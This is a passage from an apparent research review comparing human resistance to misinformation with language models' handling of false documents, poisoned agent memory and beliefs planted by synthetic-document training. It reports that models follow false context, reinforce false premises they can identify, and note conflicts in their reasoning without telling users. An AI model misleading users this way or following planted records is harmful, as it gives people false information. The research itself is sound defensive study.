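These experiments also didn't depend on the beliefs being true. One of McGuire's truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year to check for tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend for healthy people. A student with good defences for that belief would have been harder to correct. The experiments therefore measured how firmly students held their beliefs and can't show whether inoculation helps people tell true claims from false ones.

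Banas and Rains combined later inoculation experiments in a 2010 meta-analysis. The effects that Fransen and colleagues cite from it correspond to a *d* of about 0.4 compared with no treatment and 0.2 compared with supportive arguments. Here *d* is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, not the d′ of signal detection theory. At a *d* of 0.4, the average inoculated person resists an attack better than about two thirds of untreated people.

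### Warnings about one claim and training in techniques

McGuire's treatments dealt with a particular belief and particular arguments against it. Many newer ones instead teach people to recognise techniques that manipulators use on any topic, such as emotional language or fake experts. Fransen and colleagues point out that the older kind strengthens a belief a person already holds, while technique training helps people notice that a message is manipulative. Noticing this may not stop the message from influencing them.

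*Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) tested warnings about specific claims on 4,293 registered US voters before the 2024 election. Each voter read a persuasive article promoting one of five false election rumours. Before that, the treated voters read a refutation of the rumour, written by a language model using official information on election security, while the others read about office work. On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the rumour rose from 4.9 to 5.3 among untreated voters and stayed at about 4.8 among treated ones. The warning therefore worked mostly by preventing the false article from persuading people. A week later, a smaller effect on belief in the rumour remained, but a gain in general confidence in the election had disappeared.

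The best-known training in recognizing manipulation techniques is Bad News, a 15-minute browser game that people have played more than a million times. The player takes the role of a fake-news producer and tries to gain followers without losing all credibility, using six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, polarization, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023, *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*).

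Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden (2019) put a voluntary survey into the game, and about 14,000 players rated the reliability of the same five news items before and after playing. Ratings of the three false items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, and ratings of the two true ones by at most 0.04. Players seemed to judge the items better after the game, but the study had no control group. The researchers had also written the false items themselves to illustrate techniques from the game, so the test closely resembled what players had just practised.

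Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) then ran technique training on YouTube, using 90-second videos in advertising slots. Komissarov (2026) reports in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* that the videos reached about 5.4 million users at a cost of about five cents a view. Viewers became better at identifying manipulative content in later tests. The researchers had evidence that the effect lasted at least a day, but no evidence that it lasted longer.

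### How fast protection fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people that measured how long protection lasts. Some participants had a booster session after eight or nine days. The table gives the effects in standard deviations compared with untreated people.

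| Treatment | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the scientific consensus on climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language (final experiment) | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The tests differed between formats, so the rows don't give a fair comparison of them. The text dealt with a single claim, and participants then saw a misleading petition against it. The game and the video taught techniques that participants had to apply to a range of posts. Maertens and colleagues think the specific text was easier to remember and to connect with the petition. The evidence on video is also less settled than the table suggests, since they report elsewhere in the series that its effect stopped being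 statistically significant within two weeks.

The booster results suggest that resistance faded more because people forgot the treatment than because they lost motivation. In the final video experiment, the effect after 29 days was 0.23 for people who had no booster, 0.25 for those who watched the original video again, 0.26 for those who watched a reminder that misinformation is a threat, and 0.44 for those who watched a reminder of how to spot emotional manipulation. Reminding people what to look for seems to have helped, while the other two boosters added almost nothing. Across the experiments, how much people remembered of the treatment predicted their resistance better than how motivated they felt. The evidence that boosters add protection is weaker for the text, since people who read it twice did not do significantly better than people who read it once.

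Testing people can also work as a booster. In an earlier experiment by Maertens and colleagues (2021), players of Bad News who took several tests in the meantime still gave false items lower ratings 13 weeks later. In a second experiment without those tests, the effect was gone after nine weeks.

An AI agent's stored records don't fade like human memories, so these rates of decay are of little use for predicting how long an agent's protection would last. But an agent's protection probably does depend on recall, as people's does, because the agent has to retrieve a stored lesson before it can use it.

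### Better judgement or more distrust

Researchers often judged these treatments by how people rated false items. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham object that ratings of false items also fall if people become more suspicious of everything. In two of the five studies they reanalysed, researchers had collected ratings of true news but left them out of the main analysis or the published article.

Their reanalysis separates discrimination from response bias. Participants had rated items on a seven-point scale, and each point can serve as a cut-off for accepting an item. At each cut-off, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated H and F, the shares of true and false items accepted. Plotting H against F gives a curve, and the area under it measures discrimination, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Unlike d′, this measure doesn't assume that the evidence follows bell curves. For bias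 they used

B″ = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF],

which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when people are more reluctant to accept anything. The lenient and strict agents that had almost the same d′ would score 0.38 and 0.91.

| People who played the game | Discrimination before and after | Bias before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 2019 survey (13,564) | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
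| Bad News, 2020 experiment (96) | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Bad News, 2021 experiment (58) | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19, 2021 survey (1,771) | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.03, 0.13 |

In every row, bias rose clearly, while discrimination rose slightly or not at all. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games mainly make people more distrustful, and that this could do harm. For example, they regard rejecting good evidence for vaccines as arguably worse than believing that 5G masts cause COVID-19.

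Their data don't rule out a small improvement in discrimination between true and false items. In the largest survey, players accepted fewer false items and about as many true ones, which is consistent with better discrimination, although Modirrousta-Galian and Higham call the gain almost negligible. The 2021 experiment had only 58 players in the treated group and three true items against 18 false ones, so it could easily have missed a gain of that size. Still, studies with new data reached similar conclusions. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* also found more reluctance to believe and little if any improvement in discrimination. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, cites a 2024 experiment with the same pattern by Hoes and colleagues, who are independent of the games' developers.

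Other results suggest that inoculation helps people tell true information from false. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculation lowered the credibility of false information by 0.36 standard deviations and raised the credibility of true information by 0.20. Greater distrust alone would have lowered both. But such averages need careful reading, because *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, by Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, argues that the usual comparison of average ratings mixes the ability to tell true from false with the cut-offs people use.

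*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) addressed the objection using the same method as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, but with much more data. It reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and estimated discrimination and bias separately. Both games and videos improved discrimination, and neither made people more sceptical overall. This is the best evidence so far that inoculation can do more than spread distrust.

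Stafford finds the result persuasive but not decisive, because all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the false items in these experiments shared obvious signs of manipulation that real misinformation often lacks, participants could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news. More experiments of the same kind wouldn't fix this, but a test with false items that other people wrote, or that had deceived readers outside the laboratory, would be more informative.

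*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that people who had received a treatment focused on accuracy became slightly better (by 0.11 standard deviations) at recognising false statements that argue for delaying climate action. Their judgements of true statements, and of false statements supporting climate action, did not change meaningfully.

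How much distrust a treatment causes may depend on its content. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite a 2020 experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading posts lowered belief in both true and false headlines. The plain warning that Kanaan and colleagues gave to Gemini had a similar effect. A general warning gives no way to tell true items from false ones, whereas a refutation explains what is wrong with a particular claim or technique.

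### Exposure without a label

In all these treatments, someone who already knew the answer had chosen the false material, marked it as false or manipulative, and explained what was wrong with it. People rarely get that help with falsehoods in ordinary life. The control groups were closer to that situation because they read the same attacks without preparation, and their beliefs moved in the wrong direction. Belief in McGuire's truisms fell from 12.4 to 9.9, and Linegar's untreated voters came to believe the rumours more. In the climate experiment by Maertens and colleagues, untreated people lowered their estimate of scientific agreement from 84% to 80%. Repeating an unlabelled claim can even make it seem truer.

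Meeting many falsehoods therefore doesn't by itself inoculate someone against them, and the same should hold for an AI agent's records. The purchasing assistant may have read dozens of false claims in eight months, but if nobody identified them, its memory holds them as ordinary information. McGuire's refutations worked about as well after an attack as before it, so identifying a falsehood late can still help, at least for people. If a buyer discovers that a competitor planted the note in May, marks it as false and records how the deception worked, the assistant has a refuted example to compare with the next claim. Only deleting the note would remove the falsehood without giving the assistant that example.

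## Human studies of prior knowledge, repetition and age

People who know more should be harder to mislead, because they have more facts to check a new claim against. But they have usually also read and heard more claims, including false ones, and have had longer to forget where each came from. Psychologists have mostly studied these effects separately. Some of their results support the protection hypothesis and others support entrenchment, but research on errors people make with confidence contradicts the simplest version of entrenchment.

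### Repetition against knowledge

People tend to believe a claim more after it is repeated, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, volunteers read some statements for another purpose, such as rating how interesting they are, and later judge whether those statements and some new ones are true. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for an apparent shortage of small studies with weak results, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. The increase did not differ significantly between true and false statements. Repetition therefore seems to work mainly through response bias, making people readier to accept whatever they have encountered before.

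The more often people see a statement, the more they believe it. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that belief kept rising, with the largest increase at the second encounter. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, found that the effect was smaller after a month but still present.

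The usual explanation is fluency, or how easily people process a statement. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth, which often works because fluent statements are frequently true. Researchers long assumed that people rely on fluency only when they don't know the answer. On that assumption, rereading that the Atlantic is the largest ocean shouldn't persuade anyone who knows that the Pacific is larger.

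Lisa Fazio and colleagues tested this assumption in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015). Volunteers read true and false statements, half of them about widely known facts, and took a quiz that measured what they knew. Repetition made falsehoods more believable, even when they contradicted what the volunteers knew.

Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how this could happen. Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the relevant fact, F the probability that they answer "true" because a statement feels easy to process, and G the probability that they guess "true" when they can use neither knowledge nor ease. If people consult their knowledge before relying on ease, they accept a false statement with probability (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]. If they rely on ease first, the probability is F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G. The table shows the results of both models when K is 0.9,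 G is 0.5 and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.2.

| Order of the two processes | New falsehoods accepted | Repeated falsehoods accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, then ease | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| Ease, then knowledge | 14.5% | 24.0% |

The 2015 data fitted the model in which ease comes first. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes that conclusion because the original knowledge-first model had more parameters than the data could determine. A repaired version fitted seven existing data sets about as well as the ease-first model. A new experiment with 198 people included very implausible falsehoods, for which the two models' predictions differ most. Repetition raised acceptance of true statements by 0.37 standard deviations, of plausible falsehoods by 0.25 and of implausible ones by 0.17. Only the knowledge-first model fitted these results. In a second experiment,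 with 126 students, the knowledge-first model again fitted better, but the data departed significantly from both models' predictions.

The smaller effect on implausible statements may instead result from how the task measures belief. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) argue in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* that when almost everyone rejects a statement, a small increase in its credibility changes few answers. So researchers still disagree about whether knowledge weakens the influence of repetition or only makes it harder to detect.

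The studies agree that knowledge makes people reject most of the falsehoods they can recognise, repeated or not, but that repetition still makes those falsehoods somewhat more credible. Having a reason to resist doesn't remove the effect either. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found it among people whose knowledge and motives should have led them to reject the claims.

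Prior knowledge helps when people use it as they first read a statement. Ye and colleagues found a repetition effect of only 0.10 standard deviations when volunteers had judged a statement's truth at first reading, compared with 0.47 when they had simply read it. A general warning that some statements were false made no significant difference. But judging truth early helps only people who know the answer. According to the British Psychological Society, it gave no later protection against obscure falsehoods, such as the claim that Garfield was the twenty-first US president. Ye and colleagues note that even for people with the right knowledge, the benefit seems to fade after about two days.

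### False details in memories of real events

The falsehoods in those experiments concerned general facts. People can also acquire false beliefs about events they saw themselves, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. Since the 1970s, Elizabeth Loftus and many others have studied it by having volunteers watch an event, read or hear an account with false details, and then try to remember the original. *Planting misinformation in the human mind* (Loftus, 2005) describes an experiment in which people saw a man steal a girl's wallet and hurt her neck. Some then read that he had hurt her arm. Across the false details in that experiment, people remembered the misinformation as part of the original event about 47% of the time.

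However, the original memory often survives. In 1985, Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza showed people a burglar with a hammer and told some of them that it was a screwdriver. When the test offered a choice between a hammer and a screwdriver, many misled people chose the screwdriver. When it offered a hammer and a wrench, which nobody had mentioned, they usually chose the hammer. McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that misinformation doesn't damage the original memory at all. People who chose the screwdriver may never have stored the detail, or they may have remembered both versions and trusted the later one. Later analyses found a small effect even when the choice was between a hammer and a wrench, so misinformation probably does some damage to memory.

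Prior experience helps when it lets people notice that new information conflicts with what they remember. Loftus calls this principle discrepancy detection. A false detail is more likely to change a memory if the person doesn't immediately notice that it contradicts the original. Misinformation therefore works better after the original memory has faded. Warning people before they encounter misinformation can help, presumably because they then compare the new account with what they remember. Warnings given afterwards work only in limited circumstances, and in one study they failed completely when people had encountered the false detail several times.

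*The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can recall their own past with extraordinary accuracy. Even they accepted misinformation as often as other people did. One possible reason is that they also reconstruct events when they remember them, and a reconstruction can include details from elsewhere.

Direct experience of an event can also fail to protect people from misinformation about it, even outside the laboratory. Lommen, Engelhard and van den Hout (2013), in *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory*, interviewed soldiers two months after a deployment to Afghanistan and included information about an event that never happened. Seven months later, 26% of the participants reported experiencing it, although they had denied it at the interview. Soldiers with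 lower cognitive ability were more susceptible, as were those who combined high arousal with many stressful experiences on deployment. Having more real memories of stressful events may have made the false one easier to believe.

### Claims that outlast their sources

The soldiers who changed their answers had apparently remembered the content of the interview but lost track of where it came from. In *Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) explain such errors with a theory of source monitoring, the process by which people work out where a memory came from. In their theory, people infer a memory's origin from its qualities, because the memory has no label recording it. Vivid sights and sounds suggest that they saw or heard something, for instance, while traces of their own reasoning suggest that they imagined it.

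These clues are real but weak. In one experiment that Loftus reviews, some people had seen a yield sign in a simulated traffic accident and others had only had the sign suggested to them. Descriptions of the suggested sign were longer and more hedged, with fewer sensory details. But the two sets of descriptions overlapped so much that nobody could reliably tell whether the person behind a given description had seen the sign.

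Repetition can make people misremember where they learned a claim. *Repetition Creates False Memories*, an article in The Debrief, reports experiments in which people who had read a statement repeatedly came to believe that they had known it beforehand. Someone who makes this mistake may then judge later claims against a planted falsehood and reject true ones that contradict it. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error in AI agents, in which stored content can lose its source and return as the agent's "own knowledge".

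In the sleeper effect, a reader who at first distrusts a message because it comes from a political opponent may become more persuaded weeks later, after forgetting the source. Carl Hovland and colleagues found the effect among American soldiers during the Second World War. Nine weeks after watching an army propaganda film, soldiers differed more in their opinions from those who hadn't seen it than they did after five days.

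Hovland first thought that people forget the untrustworthy source, but in later experiments they could still name it when asked. Hovland and Walter Weiss therefore proposed in 1951 that the link between the message and its source weakens in memory, so that thinking of the topic brings the argument to mind without the reason for doubting it.

The sleeper effect is fragile enough that some reviewers in the 1970s advised psychologists to stop looking for it. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined the available studies and found the effect only when the arguments were persuasive and the reason for distrust was strong enough to suppress them at first. The increase in persuasion was larger when people learned about the source after reading the message. Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues had found the same in 17 experiments.

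The increase was also larger among people with more ability or motivation to think about the message. They process the arguments more thoroughly and so remember them better, which leaves them more open to persuasion once they no longer think of the source. It matters whether people learn that a source is unreliable before or after reading its arguments, because those who already know can discount the arguments as they read.

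### When corrections work

A correction tells people that a particular claim is false, not just that its source is unreliable. It usually reduces belief in the claim without removing all of its influence. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert demonstrated this in 1994 with reports about a warehouse fire. Volunteers read that a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and some later read that it had been empty. Many who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain the smoke or the explosions. The correction worked better when it came with another cause for the fire, such as arson. Without one, people kept using the false explanation because it was the only one they had.

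Falsehoods can continue to influence people after being corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. A 2020 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies of the effect, with 6,527 participants. On average, the remaining influence was small (a correlation of 0.05). Corrections were less effective when the falsehood had come from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times or when the correction came late. Each of these conditions becomes more likely the longer a falsehood goes unnoticed, so the results support a moderate form of entrenchment.

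In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a backfire effect, in which correcting a falsehood makes people believe it more. Their volunteers read mock news articles suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion, and some of the articles included a correction. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who didn't.

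The finding has not held up as a general rule. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections with more than 10,100 people on 52 political issues, chosen because backfire seemed likely. They concluded that no correction reliably caused it. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the corrected claim suited their own side.

Motive still matters, although it may affect factual beliefs less than it affects what people do with them. Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood later worked together to test corrections of statements Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign. Trump's supporters became more accurate about the facts, but their opinion of him barely changed. If the study had measured only attitudes, these people would have seemed impossible to correct.

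### Confident errors

Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe (2001) asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, and then told them the right answers. On a second test, people were more likely to correct an error if they had been confident in it. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect, and later experiments have repeated it many times. It suggests that experience doesn't simply harden beliefs, because if it did, people's most confident errors would be the hardest to correct.

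This is probably partly because people are surprised to learn that they were wrong about something they felt sure of, so they pay more attention to the right answer. Prior knowledge may also help. People tend to be confident about subjects they know well, so the correct answer is often already familiar and connects with other things they know. If so, experience makes some errors easier to correct.

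People can still accept a correction to a confident belief if they trust its source. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an agent that trusts a source at 0.99 lowers its belief from 0.95 to 0.09 after one contrary report. Volunteers in these experiments have little reason to doubt the answers the experimenter gives them. The model doesn't explain why they correct confident errors more often than hesitant ones, so we still need the accounts based on attention and memory to explain that difference.

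The hypercorrection effect is the strongest human evidence against simple entrenchment, but the old error can return. Andrew Butler, Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh (2011) gave people the correct answers and tested them either immediately or a week later. After a week, people were still more likely to correct errors they had made confidently. But when they forgot a correction, they were more likely to repeat their old answer if they had been confident in it. These experiments also used trivia and school science, in which few people have a stake, and the feedback was always true. They show that people can readily give up a confident belief, but not how well people can tell a true correction from a planted false one.

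### The errors of experts

Experts notice many mistakes that other people miss, but they also expect certain things because of what they know, and can mistake what they expect for what is there. Alan Castel and colleagues (2007), in *The Dark Side of Expertise*, had people study a list of animals that share their names with American football teams, such as bears and dolphins. People who knew a lot about football remembered more of the list than others did, but they also falsely remembered more team animals that hadn't been on it.

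Interest in a subject may have a similar effect. In *Not Strange but Not True* (2017), Ciara Greene and a colleague asked people whether they remembered various news events, including some that had never happened. People reported more true memories and more false memories about topics that interested them. About 25% reported a false memory about a high-interest topic, compared with about 10% for a low-interest topic. Part of that difference may come from guessing, since someone who follows football closely can reasonably assume they heard about a football story.

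Expertise should therefore protect people best against falsehoods that contradict what they know. A falsehood designed to fit an expert's expectations could fool the expert more easily than a beginner. If the purchasing assistant's records already showed several late deliveries from a supplier, for example, a false report that the supplier was late again would fit its expectations.

*Susceptibility to online misinformation*, the meta-analysis of 31 studies, found that people who scored higher on tests of analytical thinking were better at telling true headlines from false ones. But they were also more inclined to accept headlines that suited their politics. Formal education made no clear difference to how well people told true headlines from false ones.

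### Age

Older adults have more accumulated knowledge but a poorer memory for where information came from, and these two changes should affect resistance to manipulation in opposite directions. Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues (1994) describe evidence that ageing impairs memory for sources, and raise the possibility that it impairs this more than other kinds of memory.

Knowledge seems to protect older people against the effect of repetition. In *Competing cues*, Brashier, Umanath and colleagues (2017) showed younger and older adults statements that contradicted common knowledge, then checked what each person actually knew. Repetition made younger adults more likely to believe falsehoods even when they knew better, but it affected older adults only when they lacked the relevant knowledge. This is some of the clearest human evidence for the protection hypothesis, because older adults had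 the advantage only when they knew the relevant facts. When they don't, age may be a disadvantage. In one trivia experiment by Hassan and Barber, the repetition effect grew with age.

Weaker memory matters more when people need to recall a correction. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* found that younger and older adults had similar overall memory accuracy in most conditions, but older adults were less precise about which topics had involved a correction. Remembering a false headline together with its correction helped people recall the real news, but older adults benefited less. This difference in benefit disappeared in recognition tests, which show people the possible answers. Older adults had apparently kept the information but found it harder to retrieve without help.

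Behaviour online looks very different from behaviour in these experiments. In *Less than you think* (2019), Andrew Guess, Jonathan Nagler and Joshua Tucker studied the Facebook accounts of Americans during the 2016 election. Users over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from fake-news sites as users aged 18 to 29, although more than 90% of all users shared none. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* found that older people were better than younger people at telling true headlines from false ones, and also more inclined to call any headline false, so the difference in sharing doesn't show that older people can't recognise false news.

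Part of the difference may come from the task. Researchers who study discernment ask people whether a headline is true, which encourages them to use what they know. Facebook users get no such prompt, and may share an article because it amuses them, supports their side or comes from a friend. Some older users may also be less familiar with how false news spreads online. Motives and digital skills could therefore explain much of the sharing, even if judgement doesn't decline. The samples also differ, since older people who volunteer for online experiments may be unusually alert and comfortable with computers.

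Most of this research compares people of different ages at a single time, so it can't separate the effects of growing older from those of belonging to a particular generation. A 70-year-old in 2016 had decades more experience than a 25-year-old, but had also first encountered social media late in life. Much of that experience came from newspapers and television, where editors usually checked stories before they ran.

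## Experiments on what a model learned in training

A language model's parameters stay the same from one question to the next, so researchers can find out what a model already knows, show it a false claim, and ask the question again as if for the first time. This comes close to giving two people the same life and then changing one fact that they know, which researchers can't do.

Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the context contradicts what a model learned in training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the simple example of a question about France that follows the statement that its capital is London. Researchers usually study these conflicts by asking a question with no document in the context, then adding a document that supports a different answer and counting how often the model switches. The model fails if it switches from a right answer to a wrong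 one, or if it keeps a wrong answer when the document is right.

### Early results

The first studies seemed to contradict each other. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced the right answer in passages with a wrong one, and their models still gave the answer they had learned in training about 47% of the time. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Jian Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed these about 96% of the time.

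*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the gap to coherence. If someone changes only a name, the rest of the passage still fits the original name, and the model can pick up the mismatch, which is absent from a passage written around the falsehood. Coherence probably matters, but these results don't show how much, because the two studies also tested different generations of models and Jeripity Venkata's own experiments don't vary coherence.

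*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often models accept false information and how often they reject correct information. It paired 1,294 questions, on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news, with documents that contained either the correct answer or an altered one. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the false answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the model's own answer was wrong and the document was right, both models accepted the correction 90% of the time. This gives a d′ of about 1.0 for GPT-4o and 1.8 for Claude Opus, so Claude Opus was better at telling false documents from true ones, not just less likely to change its answer. Both d′ values are somewhat inflated because the false documents included absurd values that are easy to reject.

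Wu and colleagues also tried adding four related documents to the context. This made GPT-4o better at telling true corrections from false answers. It followed the false answer 38% of the time instead of 58%, and accepted almost as many true corrections as before (87% instead of 90%). Claude Opus got worse at telling them apart. It followed slightly fewer false answers (24% instead of 29%), but accepted only 78% of true corrections instead of 90%.

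### Recent models

Jeripity Venkata asked five newer models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and contradicted each correct answer with a single confident sentence. Views of the relevant Wikipedia page served as a rough measure of how often the fact appeared in a model's training data. In one condition, the model read the false sentence and then the question. In another, it had answered the question earlier in the conversation. Jeripity Venkata also ran a smaller experiment, with 100 questions, that included an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

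| Model | Sentence alone, well-known facts | After its own answer, obscure facts | After its own answer, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge, well-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 95% | 71% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 96% | 95% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94% | 64% | 43% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 85% | 54% | 27% |

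When the sentence came alone, four of the five models almost always followed it, however well known the fact was. Knowledge made a clear difference only after the model had stated its own answer. Even then the cause is uncertain, because the same prompt also told the model that a new source disagreed, which may have made it more careful.

These rates also overstate how often models abandoned something they knew. Without any document, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases they switched from one wrong answer to another.

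Telling the models to use their own knowledge had the largest effect. This shows that Claude, GPT and Gemini still had access to the answer they learned in training and were following the document by default. But the experiment included no true documents, which the models would presumably have ignored too, so the instruction may only have made them less likely to follow any document, true or false.

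Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, made sure the models knew the correct answers. They started with 150 questions in psychology, economics and health and kept the 86 that had a believable wrong answer and that all five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A language model then wrote an encyclopedia-style article in support of each wrong answer.

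The five models mostly adopted the article's answer, though GPT and Claude did so less often than the rest. The models also mostly adopted the document's answer on one older set of questions, but resisted it on another, FaithEval, whose documents plainly contradict common sense. Only about a third of all responses mentioned any conflict with the document, and those responses were much more likely to give the right answer. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek often noted the conflict in their reasoning but not in the reply shown to the user.

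### Which falsehoods models resist

A model's confidence in its first answer predicts resistance, but not very strongly. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the words of its unaided answer. For every increase of 10 percentage points in that probability, the model followed the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. Going from no confidence to complete confidence would therefore lower the rate by at most 45 points.

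That was still enough to build a simple defence. Wu and colleagues ranked the model's confidence in each unaided answer against its other unaided answers, and its confidence in each answer given with a document against its other answers of that kind. They kept the unaided answer if it ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%. Its errors from following false documents fell by about two thirds, while its errors from ignoring true ones rose fourfold from a very low level.

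Confidence protects a model only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. Llama 4 Maverick showed some evidence of this. When Jeripity Venkata reminded it of its earlier answer and then contradicted that answer, it changed its answer on 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

How wrong a false claim is also affects whether a model accepts it. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug for agitation. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg; the correct answer in the data was 30. It accepted 30 when a document gave that figure, but it also accepted an incorrect figure of 45. When the document gave 3, 12 or 300, it answered 20 again.

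Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from a document. Models pointed out a conflict in nearly every response to the least plausible documents and in about a quarter of responses to the most plausible ones. Luo and colleagues note that the falsehoods models don't point out are the ones users are least likely to catch on their own.

Models can sometimes reject a false passage without knowing the relevant fact. In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a passage was misinformation. When the passage contained a simple factual error, Qwen2.5-72B detected it 44% of the time if it didn't know the fact and 57% if it did. GPT-4o's rates were 88% and 91%. Peng and colleagues conclude that models also pick up inconsistencies in the text. These rates cover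 only false passages, so they may partly reflect a tendency to call any passage misinformation.

What a model learned in training can't help it with events after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025), in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, collected false claims that people take for granted in their questions, like the one in the title. When a claim had first appeared in 2025, most models went along with it in more than 70% of responses, a much higher rate than for claims from before 2024. The models rarely suggested checking the claim. The newer claims may have differed from the older ones in more than their date, and all of them came from users' questions, where a model's tendency to agree with the user also contributes to its accepting them. This tendency can also lead a model to reinforce claims it can identify as false. Llama-3.1-70B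 judged 82% of claims correctly when asked about them directly, yet it reinforced the false premise in 57% of responses.

For the purchasing assistant, almost everything that matters is like an event after the model's training cutoff. The training data is unlikely to include the status of one valve supplier's certificate, so the model has no firm answer to compare with the competitor's page. Knowledge from training might help it doubt a claim that valves no longer need certificates, but it has to rely on its records to check this supplier's certificate.

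### Planting a belief by training

In all these experiments, the falsehood was in the context and the truth was in the parameters. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) put the falsehood in the parameters as well, to test how deeply a model can "believe" it. They define belief in measurable terms, as whether the model uses the claim, defends it and represents it internally the way it does with ordinary knowledge.

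They chose 24 false facts of varying plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's cutoff and some earlier events. Others were subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, or blatant ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues tried to implant each one in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways:

- They wrote 20 persuasive sets of standing instructions and used the most effective one.
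- They edited the parameters directly, with a method that targets individual facts.
- They trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treated the fact as true, along with as many ordinary web pages.

To test *generality*, the researchers gave the model tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it. For example, a model with the false belief that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and training did well on these tasks, but the direct edits did badly.

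To test *robustness*, Slocum and colleagues told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted beliefs often collapsed, while beliefs from training mostly survived, except for some of the blatantly false ones. The trained models sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model, citing details from the synthetic documents. More time to think made little difference, and in a similar test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken the false beliefs.

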